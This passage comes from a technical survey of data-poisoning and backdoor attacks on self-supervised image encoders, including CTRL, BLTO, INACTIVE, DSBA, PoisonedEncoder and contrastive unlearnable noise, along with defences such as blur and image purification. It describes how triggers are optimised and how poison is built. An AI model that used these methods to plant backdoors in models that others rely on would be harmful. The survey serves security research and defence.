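| Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025 | yes | 72–84% | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
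| Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025 | no | 69–82% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 40.1% |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | not stated | 76–85% | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% |

Blur accounts for the low figures in the third row. Without blur, Chen, Gui and colleagues got close to the original results, though they may have poisoned more images. They give the poisoning rate as 0.5% but the number of poisoned images as about 2,500, which is 5% of CIFAR-10.

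Sun and colleagues also trained without blur, so blur doesn't explain their low figures. They credit better-trained encoders, but that doesn't fit their ImageNet-100 results, as noted earlier, or CIFAR-100 with BYOL, where CTRL reached 85.7%, twice the original figure. Longer training alone doesn't seem to defeat the attack. When Li and colleagues trained SimCLR for up to 1,000 epochs, accuracy rose to about 84% and the ASR stayed above 75%.

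Other differences between the two set-ups could matter:

- **Trigger strength at test time.** Sun and colleagues followed CTRL's published code but don't report the strength they used. Their 32.2% for SimCLR is close to the 36% that Li and colleagues got with equal strengths, so they may not have used the stronger test-time trigger.
- **The downstream classifier.** Li and colleagues trained a small network on the features. Sun and colleagues labelled each image by its nearest neighbours, which is close to what the entanglement ratio measures. Since that ratio falls before the ASR of a trained classifier does, the same encoder could score lower with nearest neighbours.
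- **Temperature.** Sun and colleagues used 0.2 for SimCLR, against 0.5 in the original, which pushes look-alike images apart harder. This can't explain the drop for BYOL and SimSiam, whose losses have no temperature.
- **The poisoned pictures.** Li and colleagues' own results ranged from 31% to 85% when they changed only how they picked the pictures. If random draws also vary a lot, luck could explain part of the gap.

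Nobody has changed these one at a time, so the cause is unknown. My guess is test-time strength, because it's the only one that could affect all three training methods and has a large measured effect. Later papers add to the confusion by using the name CTRL for different attacks. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), for example, poisons 0.5% of the data, half the usual rate, and on CIFAR-10 lists a trigger strength twice that of Li and colleagues' poisoned images.

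Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's slowly updated second encoder makes it less sensitive to the ripple, but BYOL has one too and was still vulnerable. Chen, Gui and colleagues also got 40.1% on MoCo v2 without blur, so it isn't immune.

### Larger images

On ImageNet-100 without blur, Sun and colleagues measured attack success rates of 36–47%. In their SimSiam test, described earlier, blur reduced the attack to chance level. Chen, Gui and colleagues also used blur and measured success rates between 0.1% and 4.7% with four training methods. Leaving out blur is common on CIFAR-10, but the published ImageNet recipes for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam all include it. CTRL's 20–39% on ImageNet-100 therefore applies to a victim who leaves out blur, which departs from the standard recipe and helps the attacker.

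Dai and colleagues also found an ASR near chance on ImageNet-100, at 224 × 224 pixels. They argue that a fixed change spreads too thinly over so many pixels. Their measurements show that the ImageNet-100 encoders hadn't learned to detect the trigger, let alone link it to a class. Adding the trigger to images of various classes raised the images' average cosine similarity to one another by at most 0.0002. On CIFAR-10, the increase was 0.31 with SimCLR, 0.20 with SimSiam, 0.12 with BYOL and 0.007 with MoCo v2, and the methods' ASRs fall in the same order. It is hard to say whether resolution or blur caused the failure on ImageNet-100, since Dai and colleagues don't list their augmentations.

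### Does robustness to adversarial examples invite backdoors?

Earlier work had found that self-supervised learning can make models more robust to adversarial examples. Li and colleagues speculate that this robustness and the vulnerability to backdoors both come from training the encoder to give similar features to altered copies of an image. This training makes the encoder harder to mislead with a small change, but it also mixes triggered images with target-class images in feature space.

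The robustness is disputed. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found that contrastive encoders trained without labels lost more accuracy under adversarial attack than supervised models did. It attributes this to uniformity, which spreads images out and leaves less room between classes. The gap between classes was 1.98 times the spread within them for a supervised model and 1.19 times for a self-supervised one.

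The claim about backdoors is partly right. Matching views seems to plant the backdoor, since composite attacks such as CorruptEncoder stop working when the victim trains without random crops. But training with blur also makes an encoder more invariant, and adding it made CTRL fail. More invariance can therefore help the attacker or the defender, depending on whether the encoder learns to ignore the trigger. An encoder can also be vulnerable without mixing triggered images with the target class in feature space, since CTRL's trigger reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) in supervised learning without such mixing. Testing the claim properly would require training encoders that differ only in how invariant they are, then measuring the adversarial robustness and ASR of each.

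## How are imperceptible triggers optimised to work against self-supervised encoders?

CTRL uses a hand-designed trigger made of waves selected to survive augmentation. Three later attacks, BLTO, INACTIVE and DSBA, find a trigger by optimisation. Each trains a small network, the trigger generator, which takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy, so the trigger can differ between images. BLTO only poisons data, while INACTIVE and DSBA require control of the encoder's training.

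### BLTO: a trigger trained against a simulated victim

A poisoner can't observe the victim's training, so BLTO simulates it. The attacker trains a surrogate, which is a stand-in for the victim's encoder, and adjusts the trigger according to how the surrogate responds. Sun and colleagues, who presented BLTO at ICLR in 2024, write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\; s\big(f_\theta(t_1(g(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(r))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\in D_g}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(z;\theta')$$

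Here the trigger generator *g* turns an image *x* into its triggered copy *g*(*x*), and *r* is a reference input, such as a picture of a truck. The surrogate *f* has weights *θ*. The random augmentations are *t*₁ and *t*₂, and *s* is the similarity of two feature vectors. 𝓛_CL is the ordinary contrastive loss, and *D_g* is the clean data plus triggered copies of the reference inputs.

The condition on the right is the inner loop, which trains the surrogate on the poisoned data, as a victim would. The expression on the left is the outer loop, which keeps the surrogate fixed and updates the generator so that a frog image with the trigger gets features closer to a truck's. The attacker alternates between short runs of each loop and occasionally restarts the surrogate from scratch so that the search doesn't get stuck on a poor trigger.

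The outer loop compares augmented images, so a trigger scores well only if it still works after cropping, recolouring and blur. It also has to keep working as the surrogate's training spreads the poisoned truck images apart. Sun and colleagues think varying the trigger from image to image helps with this, because it makes the poisoned images look less alike.

They tested each loop by leaving it out, with CIFAR-10 and three training methods for the victim. The table gives ASRs.

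| Loops used | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 91.3% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| Outer only (the surrogate does not learn from the poison) | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Inner only (the trigger is not optimised) | 12.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Without the inner loop, the optimisation fits the trigger to an encoder that has never trained on it. Whether the trigger also works on the victim's encoder depends heavily on the training method.

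### Results on simulated and unfamiliar victims

In the main tests, Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and let the trigger change each of a pixel's colour values by at most 8 out of 255. The surrogate always used SimSiam.

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

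Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean encoders' accuracy. The figure for BYOL on CIFAR-10 is 94.8% here and 97.2% in the previous table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Adding blur to the victim's augmentations reduced CTRL to chance level on ImageNet-100 but left BLTO at 99.1%. BLTO's attacker had included blur in the simulation, so this result is the clearest sign that optimising through the augmentations works.

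Sun and colleagues also changed other things that a real attacker couldn't predict:

| What differed from the simulation | ASR |
|---|---|
| Seven other convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 87–93% |
| A vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 83% |
| MoCo as the training method, CIFAR-10 | 82% |
| STL-10 as the downstream task, with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | 88–96% |
| CIFAR-100 images making up 50–99% of the training data | 96–99% |

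The MoCo figure is based on the assumption that the paper swapped two sets of results, as described earlier. The STL-10 test is easier than it looks because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

Oddly, the ASR was highest in the last row, where only 1% of the training images came from CIFAR-10. The poison also made up 1% of the data and consisted entirely of CIFAR-10 images. If both figures are exact, every CIFAR-10 image was a poisoned truck, and the encoder had no clean trucks to learn from.

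A similar point applies to the ImageNet-100 results, where the attacker poisoned 1,300 images of the target class, "nautilus". That is the most any ImageNet class contains, so the encoder never saw a nautilus without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, nine out of ten truck images had no trigger.

### How much of BLTO's success comes from the poison?

The outer loop rewards any change that makes an encoder represent an image of a frog like one of a truck. It doesn't separate triggers that rely on poisoned training from adversarial perturbations, which would fool a clean encoder too.

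Chen, Gui and colleagues re-ran BLTO for their Noisy Alignment paper and found that its trigger reached an ASR of 80–90% on CIFAR-10 "even without backdoor training". They therefore also report each ASR corrected for the clean encoder's ASR. The clean-encoder figures below are derived by assuming that they subtracted it, which matches the range they give.

| Dataset | Encoder | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
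|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Poisoned | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 86.0% | 90.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Poisoned | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clean | 11.1% | 30.5% | 8.5% | 17.2% |

So poisoning added only 9 to 18 points on CIFAR-10. An attacker could fool most classifiers with this trigger without poisoning any data, and a victim who removed every poisoned image would still be vulnerable. Sun and colleagues report an ASR of about 10% for encoders without a backdoor, which seems to contradict this, but they don't say which trigger they used on those encoders.

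On ImageNet-100, Chen, Gui and colleagues report much lower ASRs than Sun and colleagues' 96–100%. Blur can't be the reason, and the difference in poisoning clearly explains most of the gap. Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned about 650 images, half as many, which would leave about half the target class clean if all the poisoned images came from it. Those clean images might matter as much as the number of poisoned ones, though nobody has separated the two effects.

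Sun and colleagues describe their ImageNet-100 trigger as having tentacle-like patterns. They suggest that it is hard to crop or blur away because it covers the whole image and fits the image's content. They also suggest that its resemblance to the target class makes triggered images more similar to that class. The resemblance would explain why the trigger works on clean encoders.

### SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS

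BLTO controls the trigger's visibility with a fixed limit per pixel. INACTIVE and DSBA instead include measures of image similarity in their training objectives. The three most common compare a triggered image with its original:

- **SSIM** (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean less similar images.
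- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average size of the change in pixel values, in decibels (dB). Higher is more similar.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are. Its designers meant it to follow human judgement more closely than pixel differences do. Lower is more similar.

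For images with pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean of the squared changes in pixel values. If no value changes by more than 8, no squared change exceeds 64, so the MSE is at most 64. The PSNR is then at least 10 log₁₀(65,025/64) ≈ 30.1 dB.

The reverse isn't true. Adding 32 levels to an 8 × 8 square in a 32 × 32 image changes a sixteenth of the pixels by four times as much. The MSE is still 64 (32²/16) and the PSNR is still 30.1 dB, but a sharp-edged square is much easier to see than faint noise spread over the whole image.

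Zhang and colleagues, who designed INACTIVE, measured an average of 29.7 dB for BLTO on CIFAR-10. This is below the bound, so at least some of the images they tested must have exceeded the 8-level limit.

### INACTIVE: three aims for one trigger

Zhang and colleagues think invisible triggers fail because they resemble augmentations, and they designed the INACTIVE attack (CVPR 2025) to address this. The attacker starts from a clean encoder, as in BadEncoder, and knows which augmentations its developers used. The attacker optimises the trigger generator for three objectives.

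The first is to move triggered images away from augmented ones. Since augmentations mostly alter colour, Zhang and colleagues measure this distance in colour terms:

$$d = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H(x')-H(\tilde x)\rVert + \lVert S(x')-S(\tilde x)\rVert + \lVert V(x')-V(\tilde x)\rVert + \lVert L(x')-L(\tilde x)\rVert\big]$$

Here *x*′ is a triggered image and *x̃* is an augmented one. *H*, *S*, *V* and *L* give the hue, saturation, value and lightness of every pixel; value and lightness are two measures of brightness. Training increases *d*.

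The second aim is to give triggered images the same features as the reference inputs, which is also the first of BadEncoder's three requirements. The third aim is to keep each triggered image close to its original, with high SSIM and PSNR, low LPIPS, and a small distance between the distributions of clean and triggered images.

The attacker first trains the generator alone on the first and third aims above, then updates the generator and the encoder in turn. In this second stage, the generator trains on all three aims and the encoder trains on BadEncoder's three losses. BadEncoder's trigger is a fixed white square, so only the encoder changes during training. INACTIVE also adapts the trigger to the encoder.

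The distance *d* only roughly captures the first aim. For example, a trigger that turns the whole picture grey would have a large *d*, because about 80% of augmented copies still have some colour and would differ strongly from the triggered image in saturation. But conversion to grey is one of the augmentations, so the theorem about perfectly trained encoders rules out this kind of trigger. In practice, the third aim would discourage such an obvious change.

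### What INACTIVE achieved, and which aims mattered

INACTIVE averaged an ASR of 99.09%, with a minimum of 97.97%, on the six pairs of training set and downstream task where WaNet had averaged 10.93%. Clean accuracy averaged 73.1%, against 73.0% for clean encoders, but that average again includes gains on SVHN. On the other four pairs, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.0%.

With four other training methods, the ASR averaged 99.6%. One of those encoders, trained with SimSiam, was only 29% accurate on clean traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of clean encoders in these tests, so it's unclear whether the attack caused the low accuracy.

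They then removed parts of the method, using an encoder trained on STL-10. The floors come from GhostEncoder's tests on clean encoders.

| Part removed | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.58% | 97.97% | 99.76% |
| First aim (differ from augmentations) | 67.84% | 52.26% | 62.56% |
| Second aim (match the reference), for the generator only | 10.22% | 7.46% | 23.44% |
| The generator's head start | 75.27% | 73.33% | 13.87% |
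| Floor | 10.02% | 3.68% | 19.18% |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that making triggered images differ from augmented ones is not enough. The generator was still doing this, and the encoder was still training to match triggered images with the reference inputs. The attack nevertheless failed almost completely because the generator no longer helped the encoder make the match. One possible reason is that only colour distance opposed the stealth aim, which left the trigger too weak for the encoder to use.

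The first aim may also matter less than the second row suggests. The results table marks only two of the four parts as present in that run, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have removed something else as well, most likely the head start, which itself relies on the first aim. If so, the fair comparison is with the fourth row, where removing the head start alone reduced the ASR to 75.27% on CIFAR-10 and 73.33% on GTSRB. Removing the first aim as well would then have lowered the ASR by a further 7 and 21 points on those tasks, but raised it by 49 points on SVHN. Such inconsistent effects suggest that single runs vary a lot.

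Without the third aim, the PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.8 to 5.7 dB, a level at which the picture is barely recognisable.

### DSBA: six losses and a shared target

*DSBA* (March 2026) also alternates between training a generator and an encoder. It presents this joint optimisation, with an individual trigger for each image, as its main advance, although INACTIVE already worked that way. DSBA's additions are mostly in the losses, some of which resemble DRUPE's. It pushes the features of triggered images towards the average features of three to five reference inputs, using more references when they differ more from one another. It also automatically raises the weight of whichever objective is lagging.

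The six losses and the effect of removing each are below. In these tests, the encoder was trained on STL-10 and the downstream task was CIFAR-10. The full attack had an ASR of 99.67% in this setting.

| Loss | Listed for | What it rewards | ASR without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Encoder | Triggered images match the target, and clean images keep their features | 51.25% |
| Perceptual | Encoder | Triggered images resemble the originals to an image-recognition network | 99.65% |
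| Distribution | Encoder | Features of triggered images have the same spread as those of clean images | 99.51% |
| Effectiveness | Generator | Each triggered image matches the target | 63.62% |
| Visual stealth | Generator | High SSIM and a small overall change | 99.62% |
| Constraint | Generator | Changes within 8 levels, smooth and with few frequencies | 99.53% |

Removing the perceptual, visual stealth or constraint loss hardly affected the ASR but lowered SSIM from 0.99 to between 0.29 and 0.61. Hiding the trigger therefore barely weakened this attack, presumably because the encoder can learn to react to a faint pattern. The same restrictions do weaken a poisoning attack. Sun and colleagues found that BLTO's ASR rises with the size of the change it may make.

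More surprisingly, half of the triggered images still reached the target without the alignment loss, although nothing else directly trained the encoder to move them there. The generator had evidently learned to push them there on its own, much as BLTO's trigger does with clean encoders. The encoder's accuracy had also fallen from 84% to 60%, which may have made it easier to attack. Neither the INACTIVE nor the DSBA results include the trigger's ASR on a clean encoder, so it's unknown how much of either attack's success comes from a backdoor.

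The published algorithm holds the generator fixed while applying the perceptual loss, which can't affect the encoder's weights either because it depends only on the original and triggered images. Removing this loss should therefore have made little difference, but it halved SSIM. The printed effectiveness loss also has terms with the wrong sign, which would push triggered images away from the target. The code presumably differs from the paper in both places.

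The 8-level limit isn't strict either, because it is only one of several penalties in training and the trigger can exceed it. With a CIFAR-10 encoder and STL-10 as the task, the PSNR was 23.2 dB, far below the 30.1 dB that the limit would guarantee.

Over nine pairs of datasets, DSBA's ASR ranged from 93.14% to 99.67% and averaged 96.02%. The paper compares it with INACTIVE, which it calls IMPERATIVE, the attack's earlier name. The two attacks share six pairs:

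| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | INACTIVE, original paper | INACTIVE, re-run for *DSBA* | DSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 99.68% | 87.16% | 96.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 98.73% | 82.45% | 93.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.79% | 75.13% | 94.85% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.58% | 76.74% | 99.67% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 97.97% | 79.47% | 96.43% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 99.76% | 80.12% | 95.74% |
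| Average | | 99.09% | 80.18% | 96.10% |

INACTIVE is 3 points ahead by its designers' figures but 16 points behind in the re-run. Researchers usually tune their own attack more carefully than a competitor's, so the re-run probably understates INACTIVE's performance. There is no good reason to call either attack stronger until a third group tests both.

### Why ASRs can't be ranked across threat models

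A threat model describes what the attacker knows and controls. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker who only poisons data knows just that the victim uses self-supervised learning, while an attacker who controls training even chooses the architecture.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list INACTIVE beside poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10. With SimSiam, for example, INACTIVE has an attack success rate of 99.99%, compared with 84.63% for BLTO. They acknowledge in the caption that the threat models differ, but say the table is mainly meant to show INACTIVE's much higher success rate.

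The 15-point gap doesn't show that INACTIVE has the better trigger, because INACTIVE trains its encoder directly to recognise its trigger, while BLTO's trigger has to influence an encoder that somebody else trains for another purpose. INACTIVE's generator is also adapted to one particular encoder, so its trigger might work much less well for poisoning training data. A fair comparison would use both triggers in the same attack.

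The two ASRs also measure the chance that a triggered image succeeds under different conditions, one after somebody has downloaded the attacker's encoder and the other after somebody has trained on the attacker's images. Neither accounts for how likely that download or training is, or how many people it would affect, and a poisoner may have the advantage there.

An attacker with full control of training could surely achieve a higher ASR than a poisoner can, but a particular training-control attack may not reach that maximum, so its ASR isn't an upper limit for poisoning. Chen, Gui and colleagues describe training control as an upper limit in the Noisy Alignment paper, and their measurements on ImageNet-100 mostly fit, with BadEncoder (training control) at 94–98% and Noisy Alignment (poisoning) at 65–97%. On CIFAR-10, however, BadEncoder reached only 65–82%, and Noisy Alignment beat it with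 three of the four training methods.

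## Can poisoning damage an encoder without any trigger?

Poisoning without a trigger can make downstream classifiers mislabel a few particular pictures, or make the encoder worse overall. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) calls these targeted and indiscriminate attacks, and lists them with backdoors as the three main kinds of data poisoning. Neither requires the attacker to alter an input at test time. Targeted attacks have worked with 1% of the training data. Indiscriminate attacks need nearly all of it, so researchers mostly study them as a way for owners to stop others from training on their images.

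### PoisonedEncoder: mislabelling one chosen picture

Suppose an attacker wants classifiers to label one particular photograph of a frog as a truck. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) joins that photograph to a picture of a truck, side by side or one above the other, and adds many such pairs to the training data. Two random crops of a joined picture often show the frog in one and the truck in the other, and contrastive training then gives the two crops similar features. CorruptEncoder later used crops in much the same way to plant a trigger.

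In the main tests, Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data and used 50 reference inputs. They ran each test ten times, each time with one randomly chosen picture and target class. The table shows how many of the ten pictures the downstream classifier put in the target class. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs.

| Encoder trained on | Everyday objects (STL-10) | Face masks, worn or not | Satellite images |
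|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Each test used only ten pictures, so small differences mean little, but the attack clearly works. It also succeeded seven times out of ten on the mask task with an encoder trained on the full ImageNet. Accuracy on other pictures mostly stayed within about a percentage point of a clean encoder's.

An older attack that blends the two pictures instead of joining them succeeded less often on all six tasks. This fits the cropping explanation, because every crop of a blended picture contains both original pictures.

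Like BadEncoder, the attack depends on how the classifier labels the reference inputs. It nearly always succeeded for most STL-10 target classes, but only once in nine attempts for "dog", a class that the classifier recognised half the time.

The attacker has to know the picture in advance. Liu and colleagues tested the same image they had put in the poison, so it is unclear whether a new photograph of the same stop sign would also be mislabelled. They also made a backdoor version by adding a patch to ordinary pictures before joining them to target-class images. With the same 1% of poison, its ASR on STL-10 was 96.5%, so attackers gain far more from the same amount of poison by using a trigger, if they can alter inputs at test time.

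### Defences against PoisonedEncoder

Liu and colleagues tested five defences, and each had a serious drawback. These are the results for two of them, with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as the task:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of ten | Accuracy on other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 71.5% |
| Training without random crops | 1 | 39.1% |
| Bagging: 100 encoders, each trained on 500 random images, vote | 0 | 43.1% |

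Stopping the training early also reduced the attack's success and the encoder's accuracy. Fine-tuning the finished encoder on clean images removed much of the attack's effect without reducing its accuracy, but the defender needs a large set of images known to be clean.

The fifth defence is meant to remove poisoned images before training. Each poisoned image joins the same chosen picture to one of 50 reference inputs in one of four arrangements. This gives only 200 different images, so the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 must include repeats. Removing duplicates and then discarding the tightest clusters of similar images stopped the basic attack. But when the attacker cropped the pictures at random before joining them, the defence missed nearly all of the poisoned images.

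### Contrastive poisoning: making the training task too easy

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced an attack meant to make the whole encoder useless. It adds faint noise to every training image, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The noise is the solution to

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\, x+\delta(x)\big)$$

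where *δ*(*x*) is the noise added to image *x*, and *f* is a surrogate encoder, as in BLTO. The attacker alternates between training the surrogate and adjusting the noise, and both steps reduce the loss.

Poisoning can damage an encoder by lowering its loss. If the noise alone makes two views of an image easy to match, training does little to make the encoder learn what the picture shows. He, Zha and Katabi found that in the poisoned encoder, two views of a poisoned image had almost identical features, while two views of a clean image could be far apart.

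As in BLTO, the attacker optimises the noise through the random augmentations. For MoCo and BYOL, the calculation must also include the slowly changing second encoder. Leaving it out made the attack 10 to 20 points weaker when attacker and victim used the same method.

With all of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 44.9% for SimCLR, from 91.8% to 55.1% for MoCo v2 and from 92.2% to 59.6% for BYOL. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by less than two points. The damage carried over to other tasks. The SimCLR encoder's accuracy on clean STL-10 images fell from 78.2% to 43.1%.

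The noise does less damage if the attacker guesses the training method wrong. Noise made for SimCLR left MoCo v2 with 82.0% accuracy and BYOL with 85.4%. A version that adds the same pattern to every image in a class transfers better, but the attacker needs labels to make it. When made for BYOL, it left accuracy at 57–62% on all three methods.

The effect also fades quickly when some of the data is clean. These are accuracies for SimCLR on CIFAR-10:

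| Share of images poisoned | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

Poisoning 90% of the training images does real harm, because the victim would get a better encoder by discarding the poisoned images. Poisoning 20% does no real harm, so an attacker who controls only a small part of a web-scale dataset can't ruin an encoder this way.

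### Does noise made for supervised learning still work?

Noise that makes a dataset useless for training existed for supervised learning first, under the names "availability attacks" and "unlearnable examples". Most of it does almost nothing to contrastive learning. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, compared several kinds on CIFAR-10:

| Noise designed for | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, SimCLR |
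|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Supervised learning (error-minimising noise) | 14.7% | 89.8% |
| Contrastive learning (He, Zha and Katabi's noise) | 92.9% | 47.8% |
| Both (Ren and colleagues' noise) | 10.7% | 52.4% |

Anyone blocked by the supervised noise could train an encoder on the same images with SimCLR, add a classifier and lose almost no accuracy.

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested 13 kinds of supervised noise on SimCLR, which was 91.3% accurate on clean data. Ten left accuracy between 86% and 91%. The other three, all adversarial noise, reduced it to 37–48%. Adversarial noise pushes an image towards the features of a wrong class, whereas error-minimising noise makes the right label easy to predict from the noise alone.

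### What restores the effect

Ren and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with a term that makes the noise differ clearly between classes. The contrastive loss affects contrastive learning, and the added term affects supervised learning.

Wang, Zhu and Gao found a method that needs less computation. They kept the supervised loss but applied contrastive learning's strong augmentations while making the noise. With error-minimising noise, this lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 52.4%, compared with 83.5% when the augmentations were set to zero strength. Greyscale conversion alone lowered accuracy to 58.7% and colour jitter alone to 79.4%, while stronger cropping alone made the noise less effective. For adversarial noise, however, cropping mattered most. On ImageNet-100, the error-minimising version reduced the accuracy of four contrastive methods to 5–8%, compared with 62–66% on clean data.

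*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) supports the same approach, reducing SimCLR's accuracy from 91.7% to 52.8% by adding contrastive augmentations to a different kind of supervised noise.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) use no surrogate model in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. They blur all images of a class with the same random filter, then partly undo the blur with a second filter. The remaining traces cover the whole image and survive cropping, mirroring and colour changes, much like CTRL's ripple. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.0% to 9.3% on ImageNet-100. The change is probably easier to see than faint noise, since the average SSIM was only 0.78.

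### Is the reason the same as for triggers?

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of supervised noise to augmentation, which is also one explanation for why supervised triggers fail. Wang, Zhu and Gao's experiment supports this explanation well for noise, because they changed only the augmentations used to make the noise.

But augmentation can't be the whole reason, because the noise has to suit the training task as well as survive the augmentations. He, Zha and Katabi's noise withstands strong augmentation, yet it barely affects supervised learning, where the augmentations are milder. Ren and colleagues point out that this noise carries no information about classes, so using it doesn't help a supervised network classify images. Noise designed for supervised learning tends to form one cluster per class, which does little to help an encoder that only has to match two views of the same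 image.

The exceptions may also be related. Narcissus is the supervised trigger that kept much of its effect on SimCLR and BYOL in Sun and colleagues' tests. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on keeping or removing knowledge from models, puts it in the same broad family as adversarial noise. Perhaps patterns that resemble a real class survive better because encoders have to recognise such patterns anyway. But the survey also puts another noise, NTGA, in that family, and NTGA left SimCLR with 86.9% accuracy. The noise experiments didn't use a trigger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

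### Is the encoder itself damaged?

Published results for adversarial noise differ. He, Zha and Katabi measured an accuracy of 81.5% with SimCLR, while Wang, Zhu and Gao measured 48.4% for one version. The main difference between the studies is that the first group trained the downstream classifier on clean labelled images, while the second used the poisoned ones.

Wang, Zhu and Gao compared classifiers trained on poisoned images with classifiers trained on clean ones. Training on clean images recovered much of the accuracy lost to adversarial noise and to their own two kinds of noise, but accuracy stayed poor under He, Zha and Katabi's noise and Ren and colleagues' noise. So the encoder still learns useful features under the first three kinds of noise, but its features for clean and poisoned images differ so much that a classifier trained on one fails on the other. Only noise made with the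 contrastive loss seems to damage the encoder badly.

Wang, Zhu and Gao argue that the distinction hardly matters for protection, because someone who scrapes protected images has no clean copies. But it matters a lot for a shared encoder, whose users usually train classifiers on their own labelled images. The very low accuracies reported for noise made with a supervised loss probably overstate the harm to these users.

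### Owners who protect their images

An owner could add such noise to photographs before publishing them, so that they look normal to people but a model trained on them performs badly. He, Zha and Katabi give the example of a company that collected billions of face images without consent. Artists already use related tools, such as Glaze, which aims to stop image generators from copying their style.

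The main difficulty is that protection weakens when some images are left unprotected. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of noise, supervised networks still reached 86–88% accuracy. Training on the unprotected 20% alone gave 77%, so the networks evidently learned something useful from the protected images. Contrastive learning behaves similarly. With Wang, Zhu and Gao's error-minimising noise, SimCLR reached 69.7% when 95% of the images were protected and 52.4% when all were. Protection therefore makes most sense for an owner who controls a whole dataset, such as a hospital sharing its X-rays.

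### How trainers get round the protection

The trainer can also weaken the noise. Wang, Zhu and Gao added several countermeasures to SimCLR, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Countermeasure | Their error-minimising noise | Their adversarial noise | Ren and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 39.1% | 48.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 69.1% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Adversarial training | 80.9% | 78.4% | 80.1% |
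| Cleaning the images with a diffusion model | 83.1% | 80.8% | 83.0% |

Blur is again a simple and effective defence. Noise that has to survive conversion to grey tends to consist of fine patterns, which blur removes. Wang, Zhu and Gao don't list blur among their standard augmentations, so their strong ImageNet-100 results may not hold for a victim who follows the usual ImageNet recipe, which includes it.

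Deleting random pixels and filling them in from the rest of the image was the best defense He, Zha and Katabi tested against their own poisoning noise. It restored SimCLR's accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 79.3% for adversarial training and 47.8% for light smoothing.

Public protection tools create another weakness. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the trainer has a few unprotected images similar to the protected ones, such as photographs posted before the owner started using the tool. The trainer runs them through the tool and uses the before-and-after pairs to train a diffusion model to reverse the change. In the paper's tests, this restored the accuracy of models trained on the cleaned images to almost its original level.

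Starting from an existing encoder also helps the trainer. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that a pretrained network can learn the real content of protected images despite the noise. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain that frozen early layers keep extracting meaningful features and filter out the noise. They propose a perturbation and report that it still works in this setting. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also found in experiments that a model that seems to have learned nothing from protected images may need only a small change to its weights to recover knowledge from them.

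## Why do defences built for supervised learning miss these backdoors?

Most early backdoor defences were built for networks trained with labels. They rely on side effects of a backdoor, such as training images that the network learns unusually fast. Li and colleagues, who designed CTRL, tested whether the same side effects occur in contrastive learning. In a comparison first posted in December 2023, they ran matched attacks under supervised and contrastive training and applied the same defences to each.

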